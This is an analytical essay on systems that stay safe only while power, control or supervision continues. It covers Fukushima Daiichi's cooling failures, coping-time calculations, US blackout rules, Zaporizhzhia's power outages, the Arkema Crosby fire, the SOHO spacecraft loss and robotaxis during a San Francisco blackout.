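The Science Council estimates that the condenser would have run for about eight more hours if its valves had been designed to stay in their last position when power failed. But the Council overlooks its own timeline, which records that valve 3A closed at 15:34, before the power failed. Valves that stayed in position would have left the condenser off, and somebody would have had to restart it.

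That would have been much easier than what the operators faced, since valve 3A is outside the containment and ran on a battery. They did open it at 18:18. In computer simulations reviewed by the National Research Council, the water fell below the top of the fuel half an hour to an hour before that, while TEPCO puts this at 18:10 and the first core damage at 18:50. The reactor was producing about 10 MW of heat at 18:18, according to the Way-Wigner formula. One condenser had handled more heat than that earlier in the afternoon while running only part of the time. With the inner valves fully open, it would probably have stopped the boil-off either just in time or slightly too late.

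Even if the condenser had run from 15:37, its eight hours of cooling would have ended shortly before midnight unless its tank was refilled, and the fire engines injected no water until at least 04:00. A fire engine can pump water against about ten times atmospheric pressure, but an intact reactor would have been at about 70 times. The injection worked only because the reactor pressure had fallen, possibly because a pipe, a valve or the vessel itself had failed.

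Unit 1's condenser tank is open to the air, so operators can fill it with a low-pressure pump without depressurising the reactor. The diesel-driven fire pump was ready by 20:50. If the operators had started the condenser by about 17:00 and then kept its tank full, they might have cooled Unit 1 for much longer than eight hours. However, the Science Council says it is uncertain whether any of its suggested measures would have prevented the meltdown.

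Condenser B may have been the better chance of restoring cooling. The Science Council reports an analysis by the Atomic Energy Society of Japan that found its inner valves mostly open, and the regulator reached the same view. Connecting a portable battery to valves 2B and 3B might therefore have started the condenser, whose tank was full and had warmed only to about 70 °C. Nobody on site could have known this, because the indicator lamps for condenser B were dark.

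More time at Unit 1 could also have helped the other reactors. The explosion there damaged power cables that workers had laid for the other units and scattered debris across the site. The Science Council argues that without it, the plant's staff could have prevented the meltdowns at Units 2 and 3. This seems possible, though both units had problems of their own.

### The steam-driven pumps at Units 2 and 3

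Units 2 and 3 each had a steam-driven RCIC pump. Unit 2's pump stopped automatically at 15:28 because the water level was high. Operators restarted it at 15:39, and two minutes later the power failed. The valves on its steam line stayed open, and the pump kept running for about 70 hours with nobody able to monitor or control it.

The sources explain this differently. The Science Council says the designers made these valves to stay in position if they lost power. The National Research Council says the flood cut power to the valve motors before the isolation logic could act. If the second account is right, Unit 2 had much the same weakness as Unit 1 and escaped it because of the order in which its panels flooded. On either account the timing of the restart was lucky, because the pump would have been off if the power had failed three minutes earlier.

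For hours, staff at the emergency centre worried more about Unit 2 than Unit 1, although only Unit 1 had lost its cooling. They could not confirm that the Unit 2 pump was running until about 22:00, when workers went into the building and read a water level 3.4 metres above the fuel.

The pump failed at about 13:25 on 14 March. The Science Council attributes this to heat accumulating in the suppression pool, which reduced the pressure difference that drives the turbine. The National Research Council cites evidence that reactor pressure had risen above the pressure the pump could deliver. The water in the reactor then took about three hours to fall to the top of the nuclear fuel. Managers and operators spent part of that time debating whether to vent the containment or depressurise the reactor first. The explosion at Unit 3 had already closed a vent valve they had prepared. The fire engines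 ran out of fuel soon after they began pumping.

Unit 3's batteries stayed dry, so its operators could read the water level and control the flow. They restarted the RCIC pump at 16:03 on 11 March, switched off lights and other unnecessary loads, and sent part of the flow through a test line so that the pump would not keep stopping and starting. TEPCO's *The cause of RCIC shutdown in Unit 3* gives the design period in a station blackout as four hours, but the pump ran for about 20 hours.

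Unit 3's pump stopped at 11:36 on 12 March. TEPCO considers the most likely cause to be an automatic trip that shuts the turbine down when the exhaust pressure reaches 0.29 megapascals. An operator had read 0.25 eleven minutes earlier. Nobody recorded the pressure when the pump stopped, but the gauges could differ by about 0.02. The trip needs battery power, and Unit 2 had none, so a similar trip could not have stopped its pump. That may be part of the reason Unit 2's pump ran so much longer. The pressure in Unit 2's containment also rose more slowly, for uncertain reasons. TEPCO's four-hour design period applies to Unit 3, but if Unit 2's was similar, its pump ran for more than seventeen times that long.

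A larger steam-driven pump, the high-pressure coolant injection system, started automatically at Unit 3 an hour after the first one stopped, and ran for 14 hours. By the evening of 12 March the water-level gauge had lost power. The pump's turbine was running slowly on falling steam pressure, and the operators feared it would break and leak steam. At 02:42 on 13 March they shut it down by hand, intending to open the relief valves and inject water with the diesel-driven fire pump.

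The relief valves did not open, either because the batteries were too weak or the reactor pressure was too low to work them. An attempt to restart the large pump also failed. Reactor pressure then climbed to about 7 megapascals, more than ten times what the fire pump could deliver. Workers took about three hours to collect batteries from private cars and connect them. The superintendent did not learn of the shutdown for more than an hour, and at first he thought the pump had stopped automatically, because someone in the noisy emergency centre had misheard the word for "manually".

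The National Research Council criticises the Unit 3 operators for stopping a working pump before they had a working fallback. They then had less than two hours to get water in before core damage began. The government inquiry warned against concluding too quickly that an earlier switch would have saved the core, since much else was uncertain. That caution about the outcome is fair, but stopping the large pump first was still a mistake, because the operators could have tested the relief valves while it was running. Unit 3, which had batteries and instruments, lost the water above its fuel about 36 hours before Unit 2, which had neither.

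### Units 5 and 6 and Fukushima Daini

Units 5 and 6 had been shut down before the earthquake, but their fuel still needed cooling. Unit 5 lost all its AC power, and one of its batteries ran out at 01:00 on 12 March. Several of its safety systems were unavailable because workers had been pressure-testing the reactor.

Unit 5 had two advantages over Units 1 to 3. Its decay heat was low, which gave staff more time, and Unit 6 still had a generator. The generator was air-cooled, stood above the flood level, and had working switchgear. Before the accident, staff had placed a cable for connecting the two units, and by 05:00 on 12 March it was carrying power to Unit 5. This restored the instruments, so operators could monitor the unit.

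Operators at Units 5 and 6 forced open a nitrogen line to work a vent valve and lower the reactor pressure, laid about 70 metres of cable, and later installed temporary seawater pumps. Both units reached cold shutdown on 20 March with their fuel undamaged. TEPCO credited training and cooperation, but the National Research Council gives more weight to the surviving generator, the low decay heat and the improvised repairs.

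The same earthquake and tsunami hit Fukushima Daini, TEPCO's other plant in the area, which has four reactors. Some of its power sources survived, operators could share power between units, and none of its reactor cores were damaged. The National Research Council credits emergency procedures and training for this outcome, while acknowledging that the surviving power also helped. Those procedures required working instruments and valves, so Daini is weak evidence that better procedures alone would have saved Daiichi's Units 1 to 3.

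### Isolation against cooling

The closing signal at Unit 1 was fail-safe against the loss of reactor water and steam through a broken pipe, but the closure it triggered was a failure with respect to overheating. *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* calls the arrangement "fail-dangerous" in that situation. Both descriptions are correct because the same pipe was used for cooling and could also leak.

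If the valves had opened on loss of power, the condensers would have started on their own, which would have been the right result that afternoon. But nobody could have counted on that in advance, because a strong earthquake can break a pipe and cut the power at the same time, and open valves would then drain the reactor's water outside the containment. Even with intact pipes, both condensers running freely would have exceeded the cooling limit of 55 °C an hour, which protects the reactor vessel from thermal stress, although that is a much smaller harm than a meltdown.

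Valves that stay in their last position when power fails leave the cooling system as the operators last set it. The operators had just started the pump at Unit 2, but at Unit 1 they had just stopped the condenser, which had been on for only about six of the 34 minutes before the power failed. This design worked well at Unit 2, but it is hard to defend as a safety principle because the outcome depends on when the power fails.

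No fixed direction would therefore have been right for both hazards. There is a reasonable argument for closing, because a broken pipe does harm within seconds or minutes, while a reactor that has lost its cooling takes a couple of hours to uncover its fuel. Dealing with the faster hazard first makes sense if someone can discover a mistaken closure and reverse it before the fuel is uncovered. The design also makes more sense if another system can cool the reactor in the meantime. Unit 1 had one, a high-pressure injection pump, but its controls needed direct current, which the flood had also knocked out.

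A better circuit would have distinguished a detected pipe break from a loss of power, so that losing power did not automatically count as a break. Operators still would not have known from the circuit whether the pipe was sound, but the decision would have been theirs, provided they had a gauge and power to move the valve. The National Research Council notes that nuclear plants contain many interlocks whose behaviour is not apparent from the control panel, and recommends borrowing design principles from aviation to make them easier to anticipate. At Unit 1, the operators had no lamps or procedure to help them determine what the loss of direct current had done, and two of the four valves were inside the containment, where nobody could turn them by hand.

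## How long a stopped system can be left alone

An active safe state can survive an interruption of the function that maintains it if someone restores that function soon enough. Unit 5 at Fukushima Daiichi, for example, survived a night without AC power. The coping time runs from the loss of a needed function to the point at which restoring it can no longer prevent harm. To prevent harm, the restoration time, which is how long people take to get the function back, must be shorter than the coping time.

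### A formal test for passive and active safety

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, makes the distinction between passive and active safe states exact. Let x be the state of a system, such as the temperature and level of the water in a fuel pool together with the heat output of the fuel. The state changes according to

dx/dt = f(x, u)

where u is the control input, such as the flow from a pump. The equipment permits some range of inputs, and u = 0 means that nobody and nothing intervenes. Let S be the set of harmless states.

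A state in S is passively safe if the system stays in S forever with u = 0. It is actively safe if the system would leave S with u = 0, but some permitted control can keep it there. These two kinds of state together form the *viability kernel* of S, a term from Jean-Pierre Aubin's viability theory. S can also contain states outside the kernel, where no harm has happened yet but no permitted control can prevent it.

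A system can become certain to fail before it is damaged. For example, a car rolling at 20 metres a second towards a wall 100 metres away will hit it in 5 seconds. Brakes that slow the car by 8 metres per second every second need 25 metres to stop it, so the driver must brake within 3.75 seconds. If the driver brakes later than that, the car is certain to crash, even though it is still undamaged until it reaches the wall.

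The exit time is when the unattended system leaves S, which is 5 seconds in this example. The coping time is the last moment the system is still in the viability kernel, which is 3.75 seconds. Coping time is never longer than exit time, and reporting only the exit time overstates how long people have to act. The two are nearly equal if the restored function works at once and at full strength. They differ when a pump takes an hour to connect, or when the failure has become self-reinforcing. For example, overheated fuel cladding gives off extra heat as it reacts with steam, so a flow of water that would have been enough earlier may no longer be.

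The answer also depends on which controls and stocks an analyst counts. The fire engines at Unit 1 could not pump water into a reactor at full pressure, so a crew with only fire engines had a smaller viability kernel than one with a working high-pressure pump. A plant running on diesel generators with no way to get more fuel is outside the kernel unless its decay heat falls far enough before the tanks are empty. The plant still looks actively safe if x covers only temperatures and water levels and omits the diesel in the tanks.

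For nuclear fuel, that last condition is realistic in the long run. Spent fuel normally stays under water for at least five years, according to World Nuclear News' *Water levels to be increased in Zaporizhzhia's used fuel pools*. Operators can then replace this active safe state with a passive one by moving the fuel to dry casks, which air cools without pumps.

### A fuel pool, step by step

Take a pool with 1,000 tonnes of water at 30 °C and spent fuel that gives off a steady 1 MW. All cooling stops. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4,190 joules, so the time to reach 100 °C is

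(10⁶ kg × 4,190 J/kg per °C × 70 °C) / 10⁶ W ≈ 293,000 s ≈ 81 hours

Boiling off a kilogram takes 2.26 million joules. If the top of the fuel emerges when half the water has gone, that takes a further

(5 × 10⁵ kg × 2.26 × 10⁶ J/kg) / 10⁶ W ≈ 1,130,000 s ≈ 13 days

The exit time is therefore about 16.5 days. Both parts of that time are proportional to the mass of water and inversely proportional to the heat output, so fuel that gives off twice the heat would leave half the time. A real pool also loses some heat to the air and concrete, which lengthens the time, but a leak could shorten it drastically.

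Replacing the water that boils away is enough to prevent harm here, even if the original cooling system is not repaired. At 1 MW the pool loses 1.6 tonnes of water an hour, which two garden hoses could roughly replace. But the water also shields anyone standing at the edge from radiation. Suppose that the pool is 12 metres deep, with the fuel in the lower half, and that workers have to leave once only 3 metres of water cover the fuel. They reach that point after about ten days. The coping time is therefore ten days if a crew has to carry a hose to the poolside, but a pipe laid beforehand and fed from outside the building extends it to more than sixteen.

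### Coping time against restoration time

A coping time of ten days is long if repairs take hours and short if they take weeks. The simplest model treats restoration times as exponentially distributed. If the mean restoration time is r, the probability that the function is still missing after a coping time c is

P = e^(−c/r)

If repairs take 8 hours on average, a system that can cope for 8 hours fails in 37 per cent of outages. One that can cope for 72 hours fails in about 0.01 per cent. Extra coping time looks very effective, since every additional 8 hours divides the risk of failure by 2.7.

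The model also implies that the pool in the example would run dry in fewer than one outage in 10²¹. That figure is not credible, because the model uses an exponential distribution, in which the expected remaining wait is still only 8 hours after three days without power. In practice, an outage that has lasted three days is probably a severe one, with broken pylons or blocked roads, and the expected remaining wait is longer than it was at the start.

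Suppose instead that 19 outages in 20 are ordinary and last 8 hours on average, while the other one in 20 lasts ten days on average because the event that caused it also obstructs the repair crews.

| Coping time | Failures if every outage is ordinary | Failures if 1 in 20 also delays the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 37% | 40% |
| 24 hours | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| 72 hours | 0.012% | 3.7% |
| 16.5 days (the pool) | below 10⁻¹⁹% | 1.0% |

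Severe outages add little to the risk of a system with a short coping time, because it fails often anyway. They cause nearly all the failures of a system that can cope for three days, and make its risk about 300 times as high. The figures of one in 20 and ten days are invented, but the pattern holds for any small share of much longer outages. Past records give limited protection against overlooking severe outages. A plant with 30 recorded outages has a 21 per cent chance of having had no severe ones, and its engineers could then fit the first column to their data in good faith.

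A single event can disable several backups at once, which is called common-cause failure. At Fukushima Daiichi, one tsunami flooded nearly all the generators or their switchgear. If each generator fails to start once in 50 attempts and the failures are independent, two generators both fail once in 2,500 attempts and three all fail once in 125,000. The beta-factor model, a common way to allow for shared causes, assigns a fixed share of failures to causes that disable every unit at once. If that share is 5 per cent, two generators both fail about once in 700 attempts and three all fail about once in 1,000, so the third reduces the risk by only about a quarter. Money would probably be better spent on making one of the three different, e.g. by placing it on higher ground and cooling it with air.

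### The American blackout rules

The United States has had a rule on coping with station blackouts since 1988. The NRC's *Item A-44* traces the concern to numerous reports of emergency diesel generators failing to start and run. Section 50.63 of the federal regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Loss of all alternating current power*, requires each light-water reactor to withstand a station blackout "for a specified duration" and recover from it. The plant must be able to keep its core cool and its containment intact for that time.

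Four factors determine how long a plant must be able to withstand a blackout: how many emergency power sources it has, how reliable they are, how often it is likely to lose the grid, and how long the grid will probably take to return. Under the NRC's guidance, the required duration is between 2 and 16 hours, and for most American plants it was 4 or 8. Because it depends partly on probabilities, this duration is a poor guide to the physical limit. A plant with a steady grid and spare generators gets a shorter duration because a blackout there is less likely, even if its core would heat up just as fast.

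The NRC defines "coping duration" as the time from the start of the blackout until power returns to at least one of the switchboards needed for safe shutdown. The name can mislead, because in the terms used above this is an assumed restoration time. The plant complies if its coping time is at least as long.

A plant can also comply by having another power source. The definitions in eCFR require that this source not normally be connected to the grid supply or the emergency generators, and that it have "minimum potential for common mode failure" with either. If operators can start it within ten minutes, the plant needs no coping analysis. The rule thus addresses common causes within a single unit but not across units, because, as the NRC acknowledges, it assumed that only one unit of a multi-unit site would black out. At Fukushima Daiichi, five of the six units lost their own AC supply within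 minutes.

The NRC responded with an order in 2012 and made it permanent in 2019 as section 50.155. Plants must now plan for an external event that removes all AC power and normal access to cooling water at every unit on the site at once. The industry's plan, called FLEX, has three stages. Operators first rely on installed equipment such as steam-driven pumps and batteries. They then connect portable pumps and generators kept on site and protected against floods and earthquakes. Finally, heavier equipment arrives from one of two national depots, in Memphis and Phoenix, which aim to deliver within 24 hours. The rule also covers spent-fuel pools, which must have a water-level gauge that staff can read from a distance.

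Section 50.155 requires the plant to be able to continue indefinitely with outside help, rather than for a fixed number of hours. This is closer to the formal test than a four-hour limit. It also addresses the weakness in the restoration model, because a portable pump that fits several connection points can work without anyone repairing whatever the flood destroyed. However, people must still be able to reach the connection, roads must be open, and the rule's planning scenario is a natural disaster that ends. Both sections may change. According to Power Magazine, the NRC proposed a package of 17 measures on 1 July 2026 that would amend several parts of its regulations, including Part 50, which contains both sections.

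### Zaporizhzhia

Russian forces have held the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in southern Ukraine since March 2022. None of its reactors has produced power since September 2022, and the last entered cold shutdown, with its coolant below boiling point, in April 2024. Gorchakov (2025), of the environmental group Bellona, puts the remaining heat at no more than 0.8 MW per reactor, or 2.5 MW per unit with its fuel pool. That is little heat for a plant of this size, but the fuel still needs cooling. The whole site was drawing 11 MW of power in September 2026.

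*Outages Rising at Zaporizhzhia Power Plant* (Rostampour, 2026) reports that ten power lines served the plant before the war. The plant now relies on one, a 330-kilovolt line called Ferosplavna-1. The main 750-kilovolt line has been out since 24 March 2026, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Update 346*, and its damaged section crosses the river that forms the front line. Whenever Ferosplavna-1 fails, the plant runs on its diesel generators. It lost all outside power for the tenth time on 23 September 2025, after three and a half years of war, and for the 28th time on 25 November 2026.

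Military activity caused the outage of 20 August 2026 by cutting the line, and it also disrupted the diesel supply and delayed the repair. World Nuclear News' *IAEA concern over diesel supply for Zaporizhzhia generators* (2026) reports that it had led to the postponement of a diesel delivery planned for May. The plant's operators said that shelling of the access roads prevented them from replenishing their stocks. By the end of August the IAEA was warning of a station blackout within about ten days. Ukrainian technicians restored the line in three days, but they could start only after the agency had arranged a local ceasefire. World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (2026) puts the whole outage at 18 days, so about five-sixths of that time was spent waiting for permission and safe conditions.

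The September 2025 outage lasted even longer, about a month. Gorchakov notes that crews had repaired similar breaks within hours, and that satellite images analysed for Greenpeace showed no visible damage to the line. He suspects that Russia was delaying the repair to justify connecting the plant to its own grid. Russia blamed military action. *IAEA Director General* (2025), from the Ukrainian state operator Energoatom, says Ukraine was ready to repair a backup line if the Russian military guaranteed the crew's safety. Whoever was right, a party to the conflict could influence how long the outage lasted, and no probability distribution fitted to peacetime repairs allows for that. With a mean of 8 hours, fewer than one outage in a trillion should last more than ten days, but Zaporizhzhia had three in fifteen months.

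Estimates of how long the fuel could survive a complete loss of power agree fairly well.

| Source | Date | Time from total loss of power to fuel damage |
|---|---|---|
| Greenpeace | October 2025 | At least two weeks, possibly more than a month |
| Gorchakov | October 2025 | At least two to three weeks |
| ANVS, the Dutch nuclear regulator | September 2026 | About three weeks |

The Greenpeace figure comes from Ukrainska Pravda's *Record blackout at the Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* (2025) and covers twelve heat sources, six reactors and six pools, which would not all overheat at the same rate. ANVS's *Power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant under pressure* (2026) focuses on the pools and attributes the slow pace to four years of shutdown. As a rough check, Gorchakov's upper limits leave about 1.7 MW for a pool, at which the 1,000-tonne pool above would last just under ten days.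 The longer published estimates must be based on less heat or more water. That is plausible, since Gorchakov calls his heat figure conservative, but two weeks seems a safer basis for planning than three.

These estimates start when the generators stop. A plant that has just lost the grid can still run on diesel, so at the beginning of September 2026 Zaporizhzhia had ten days of fuel and then perhaps two or three weeks of slow boiling. Reports that mention only the ten days make the danger seem closer than it was. Still, ten days was not long for a plant that might wait weeks for a ceasefire. Nuclear plants generally store enough diesel for seven days because they assume a tanker can arrive within the week.

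*Arrangements in the event of a total loss of external power supplies* (2022), by the French radiological safety institute IRSN, lists a truck-mounted pump for topping up the pools and a mobile generator, with fuel for three days beyond the seven days covered by the fixed equipment. A pool at 1.7 MW boils off about 65 tonnes a day, which a pump delivering 60 tonnes an hour would replace in a little over an hour, so three days of pumping could keep the pool topped up for much longer than three days. In the summer of 2026 the operators also raised the water levels in the pools. In the example pool, every extra 100 tonnes adds about three days.

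The operators stretched their supplies further after the line failed again at 05:28 on 25 November 2026. Four generators started automatically, and staff later stopped two to save fuel. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that they also turned off the site's heating and every pump that removes heat from the reactors, leaving only the pool pumps at Units 1 and 6 running. The coolant was warming but remained within its limits, and staff planned to restart the pumps from time to time. With two generators running, the diesel would last more than ten days.

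This is an active safe state under intermittent control. To stay within the viability kernel, the pump does not have to run continuously, but someone must start it before the system reaches the boundary. Leaving the pump off saves diesel, but it also leaves less time to respond if the generator fails, because the water is already warm. In the example pool, starting at 60 °C instead of 30 °C cuts the time to boiling from 81 hours to 47, but cuts the total time available only from about 16.5 days to 15. For nuclear fuel this old, saving several days' diesel was worth the lost time.

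The power line was restored at 17:46 on 5 December, ten and a half days after it failed, under the ninth local ceasefire, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Zaporizhzhya nuclear power plant reconnects to Ukraine’s power grid* (2026). The plant's Russian-controlled management confirmed this, according to New Vision's *Russia says power to Ukraine nuclear plant restored after truce* (2026). At the end of that week the plant had a single line, as it had at the start of the autumn.

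The plant needs water as well as electricity. IAEA's *Update 311* describes a dam that the plant built to separate one of its channels from the cooling pond, because the channel supplies water to systems that keep the reactors in cold shutdown. Wells provide the cooling water for the reactors. Rostampour reports that attacks on the local electricity network in July 2026 interrupted the water supply to parts of the site, though the wells remained available. By then, more than two-thirds of the radiation monitoring stations around the plant appeared to have stopped sending data, some of them for lack of power. The conditions most likely to cause a release would therefore also make it harder to track.

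All the estimates in weeks depend on the reactors staying off. By the Way-Wigner formula, a 3,000 MW (thermal) reactor of this type that has run at full power for a year still produces about 13 MW of heat one day after shutdown. That is at least 16 times as much as each Zaporizhzhia reactor produces now. If Russia restarted one and the line failed again, the operators would have hours or a few days to restore its cooling. In November, arranging a ceasefire and repairing the line took more than ten days.

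## Other safe states that depend on power, control or supervision

Like nuclear fuel, some other systems stay safe only while something keeps working. A chemical plant in Texas needed electricity to keep its stock cold, a solar observatory needed control over the direction it faced, and a fleet of robotaxis in San Francisco needed people to respond to the cars' queries. In each case, stopping normal operation did not prevent the worst harm, which occurred afterward.

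### Power: cold storage at Crosby

The chemical company Arkema makes organic peroxides at Crosby, near Houston. Plastics manufacturers use these chemicals to start reactions because the bond between their two oxygen atoms breaks easily. For the same reason, peroxides decompose slowly in storage and give off heat. *Organic Peroxide Decomposition, Release, and Fire at Arkema Crosby* (2018), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), reconstructs how the plant lost the cooling that kept the decomposition slow.

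A container of peroxide loses heat roughly in proportion to how much warmer it is than its surroundings, while decomposition speeds up much more steeply with temperature. In cold surroundings, heat production and heat loss balance, and the container settles slightly above air temperature. In warmer surroundings, the peroxide produces heat faster than it can lose it, and it may burst its packaging or catch fire. The lowest surrounding temperature at which this happens within a week is the self-accelerating decomposition temperature. It depends on the packaging as well as the chemical, because a larger container has less surface per kilogram to lose heat through.

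This makes refrigerated peroxides harder to look after than spent fuel in one respect. They remain nearly as dangerous after a month in storage and produce more heat when they warm up, whereas decay heat falls with time whatever the fuel's temperature.

The Crosby plant held about 166 tonnes of peroxides that needed refrigeration, in seven warehouses kept between −29 and −18 °C. The critical temperatures of the eleven products ranged from −5 to 45 °C, so the most sensitive would have decomposed dangerously even on a cool day. On Friday 25 August 2017, with Hurricane Harvey approaching, Arkema halted production and left a crew of about twelve on site. Halting production stopped the stock from growing, but the peroxides already there were in an active safe state with respect to fire, which lasted only as long as someone kept them cold.

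The plant had several ways to keep its stock cold. Each warehouse had at least two refrigeration systems, and two diesel generators could power them if the grid failed. A tank holding up to 18 tonnes of liquid nitrogen could cool the buildings without electricity. As a last resort, workers could move the stock into refrigerated truck trailers, which normally ran for more than a week on a full tank of fuel.

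Employees had expected 40 inches (about a metre) of rain to leave one or two feet of water on the site. The plant's gauge recorded just over 39 inches, but the water rose to more than five feet. Water was also collecting from the surrounding area, and the flood kept rising through long spells without rain.

By Sunday night the crew had switched off six of the seven warehouses to keep water from short-circuiting live equipment, and had moved the stock out. The main transformers failed at about 02:00 on Monday. One generator failed soon afterwards, and workers shut down the other at about 05:00 before the water reached its electrical parts. The plant supervisor had raised the nitrogen connection by a foot, but by morning it was under water. Then the forklifts and the trucks that pulled the trailers broke down. The crew carried the last 2,160 containers to a trailer by hand, finishing by flashlight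 around midnight.

Nine trailers now held the entire stock, six on high ground and three in the flood. Arkema's staff estimated that the peroxides would reach their critical temperatures within a few days if the trailers lost power. The three flooded trailers had probably lost their cooling by Tuesday morning. One started smoking late on Wednesday and burned overnight, and the other two burned on Friday afternoon. The first trailer therefore caught fire roughly two days after losing cooling, and the others after three or four. The coping time was somewhat shorter, because restarting the refrigeration would have done little once a trailer was smoking.

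Restoration would have taken longer than that in any case. Boats had evacuated the crew on Tuesday, and drivers could not reach the plant. The CSB notes that the company would have had to decide before the flood, possibly before the hurricane made landfall, to move the peroxides elsewhere, because finding enough drivers licensed for hazardous cargo could take days or weeks. A company that stores such chemicals therefore has to decide, while the danger still looks remote, whether to move them.

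Emergency services evacuated about 205 residents from within 1.5 miles (2.4 km) of the plant, but kept a highway through the zone open for hurricane relief. Twenty-one people, including police officers who had driven through the smoke, sought medical attention after exposure to the fumes.

The six trailers on high ground were probably still refrigerating their contents when the responders deliberately burned them on Sunday 3 September. Remote sensors measured the air temperature inside the trailers but not the temperature of the peroxides, and the crew had loaded the trailers too hurriedly to record exactly which products were in each. Nobody could safely open a trailer to check. Waiting might have taken days or weeks, and the residents wanted to go home. The fire destroyed the stock but permanently removed the hazard, so the responders no longer had to rely on a safe state that depended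 on refrigeration they could neither inspect nor maintain.

The flood caused a common-cause failure, as the tsunami did at Fukushima Daiichi. In its hazard analysis, Arkema counted the generators, the nitrogen and the trailers as separate layers of protection and documented no flood risk, although its insurer had pointed one out in 2016. The CSB thinks the safeguards would probably have withstood a 100-year flood, which has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any year.

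### Control: the emergency mode of SOHO

The Solar and Heliospheric Observatory (SOHO), a joint mission of NASA and the European Space Agency, observes the Sun from about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. Its solar panels have to face the Sun, or it loses electricity and heating. If its electronics detect a serious fault, SOHO enters a safe mode called Emergency Sun Reacquisition, in which simple hard-wired circuits take over from the main computer and fire thrusters to keep it pointing at the Sun. The designers intended SOHO to be able to stay in this mode for at least 48 hours, so that engineers had time to find the cause of the fault.

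This safe state needs continuous control. A Sun sensor detects when the spacecraft tilts away from the Sun but not when it rolls around the line to the Sun, so the emergency mode depends on a gyroscope, Gyro A, to detect roll. Gyro B separately checks for excessive roll, and Gyro C normally serves the main computer.

In June 1998 the operators switched off Gyro A after a calibration to extend its life. Onboard software was supposed to restart it whenever the emergency mode began, but somebody had modified the command sequence and left out the instruction that enabled this. The operators did not know that the spacecraft's safe mode no longer worked as designed. The investigation board's report, NASA/ESA (1998), describes the next few hours, given here in US Eastern time.

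At 19:16 on 24 June, SOHO entered emergency mode because of a false alarm. The operators had left Gyro B on the wrong setting, which multiplied its readings by 20. They corrected the setting and, at about 22:20, put the spacecraft into a recovery mode in which the computer used Gyro A to measure roll.

A gyroscope of this kind shows a slight rotation even when the spacecraft is not rolling, and the computer subtracts this known error. Gyro A was not spinning and read zero, so the subtraction created an apparent roll of about 2.8 millionths of a radian per second. After nearly 15 minutes this added up to about 0.14 degrees. The computer fired the thrusters to correct the apparent roll, which made the spacecraft start rolling. Gyro A still read zero, so the computer had no measurement of this roll.

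Gyro B detected the real roll, and SOHO went back into emergency mode at 22:35. The operators had one gyroscope showing rotation and another showing none. They concluded that Gyro B was faulty and switched it off, which removed the only working check on the roll rate. They restarted the recovery, and the thrusters spun the spacecraft faster. At 00:38 it had tilted more than five degrees from the Sun and entered emergency mode for the third time. A fast-spinning body does not respond to a sideways push as a still one does, so the circuits could not steady it. Contact ended less than six minutes later.

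The spacecraft's equipment had not malfunctioned. According to the NASA/ESA board, the operators could have prevented the loss at any time in those five hours by checking whether Gyro A was spinning. SOHO had stored the last three sets of readings taken before each emergency for this purpose, and the written procedure required operators to examine them before attempting a recovery. The control centre could not display them conveniently, a defect reported in 1994.

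The coping time is hard to determine. Contact lasted about five and a half hours after the first emergency, but the operators' commands caused much of the deterioration. After the second emergency, SOHO still faced the Sun and had enough power and acceptable temperatures, but it was rolling and its emergency mode had no working roll gyroscope. It might have stayed like that for minutes or for many hours. The 48-hour design figure assumed a spinning gyroscope.

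SOHO's operators began the second recovery 15 minutes after the emergency that prompted it. The board attributes the haste to a crowded schedule, thin staffing and a wish to resume scientific observations. A similar shortcut in March had turned one emergency into two but caused no lasting damage, which gave the team false confidence. Earlier action might have saved the stock at Crosby, but the SOHO team would have done better to leave the spacecraft alone while they read the stored data. Restoring normal operation as fast as possible is therefore wrong for some active safe states. The right speed depends on how long the state will last and on whether anyone has checked that it is working.

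Operators later regained contact with SOHO. ESA's *Efforts to recover SOHO spacecraft continue as inquiry board co-chairs named* (1998) explains that its solar panels might receive more sunlight each day as it moved around the Sun, perhaps enough to charge its batteries within weeks. Its operators did not know for six weeks whether they would hear from it again, according to Physics World, and then had to warm its fuel carefully to avoid rupturing the tanks. By December SOHO was facing the Sun with all its instruments on, but ESA's *SOHO Recertification Board recommendations* (1998) records that it no longer had a spare roll gyroscope, so recovering from future faults would be riskier.

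### Supervision: robotaxis and the minimal risk condition

A driverless car also has a safe mode, which is usually to stop. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021), from the engineering society SAE International, calls the result a "minimal risk condition" and defines levels of driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 3 the car drives itself, but a person must be ready to take over. At level 4 the automated system must handle its own failures on the roads and in the conditions its developer designed it for.

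In J3016, a *minimal risk condition* is the stopped state a car reaches to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not finish its trip. At level 4 and above, the car has to reach this state without a human driver. The state may range from parking at a depot to stopping in the lane, depending on the failure and the surroundings.

A "minimal" risk can still be unacceptable. If a car cannot steer, stopping in its lane may be the best remaining option and still be dangerous. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) makes this point about stopping in general. In IEC 61508's terms, the car has reached a safe state only if the remaining risk is tolerable. The definition of a minimal risk condition also focuses on crashes, so a car can meet it while blocking an ambulance.

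Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, add that the approach assumes other road users can adapt to a stationary vehicle. In one incident they survey, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach in 2023. In 2026, a robotaxi stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and blocked an emergency vehicle.

### The San Francisco blackout

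On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of San Francisco. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars spent some time in the blackout area between noon and 23:00.

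Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. When a car is uncertain, it may ask a remote assistant to confirm that it can go. The assistant sends advice rather than driving the car, and the car waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. The checks had worked in smaller outages.

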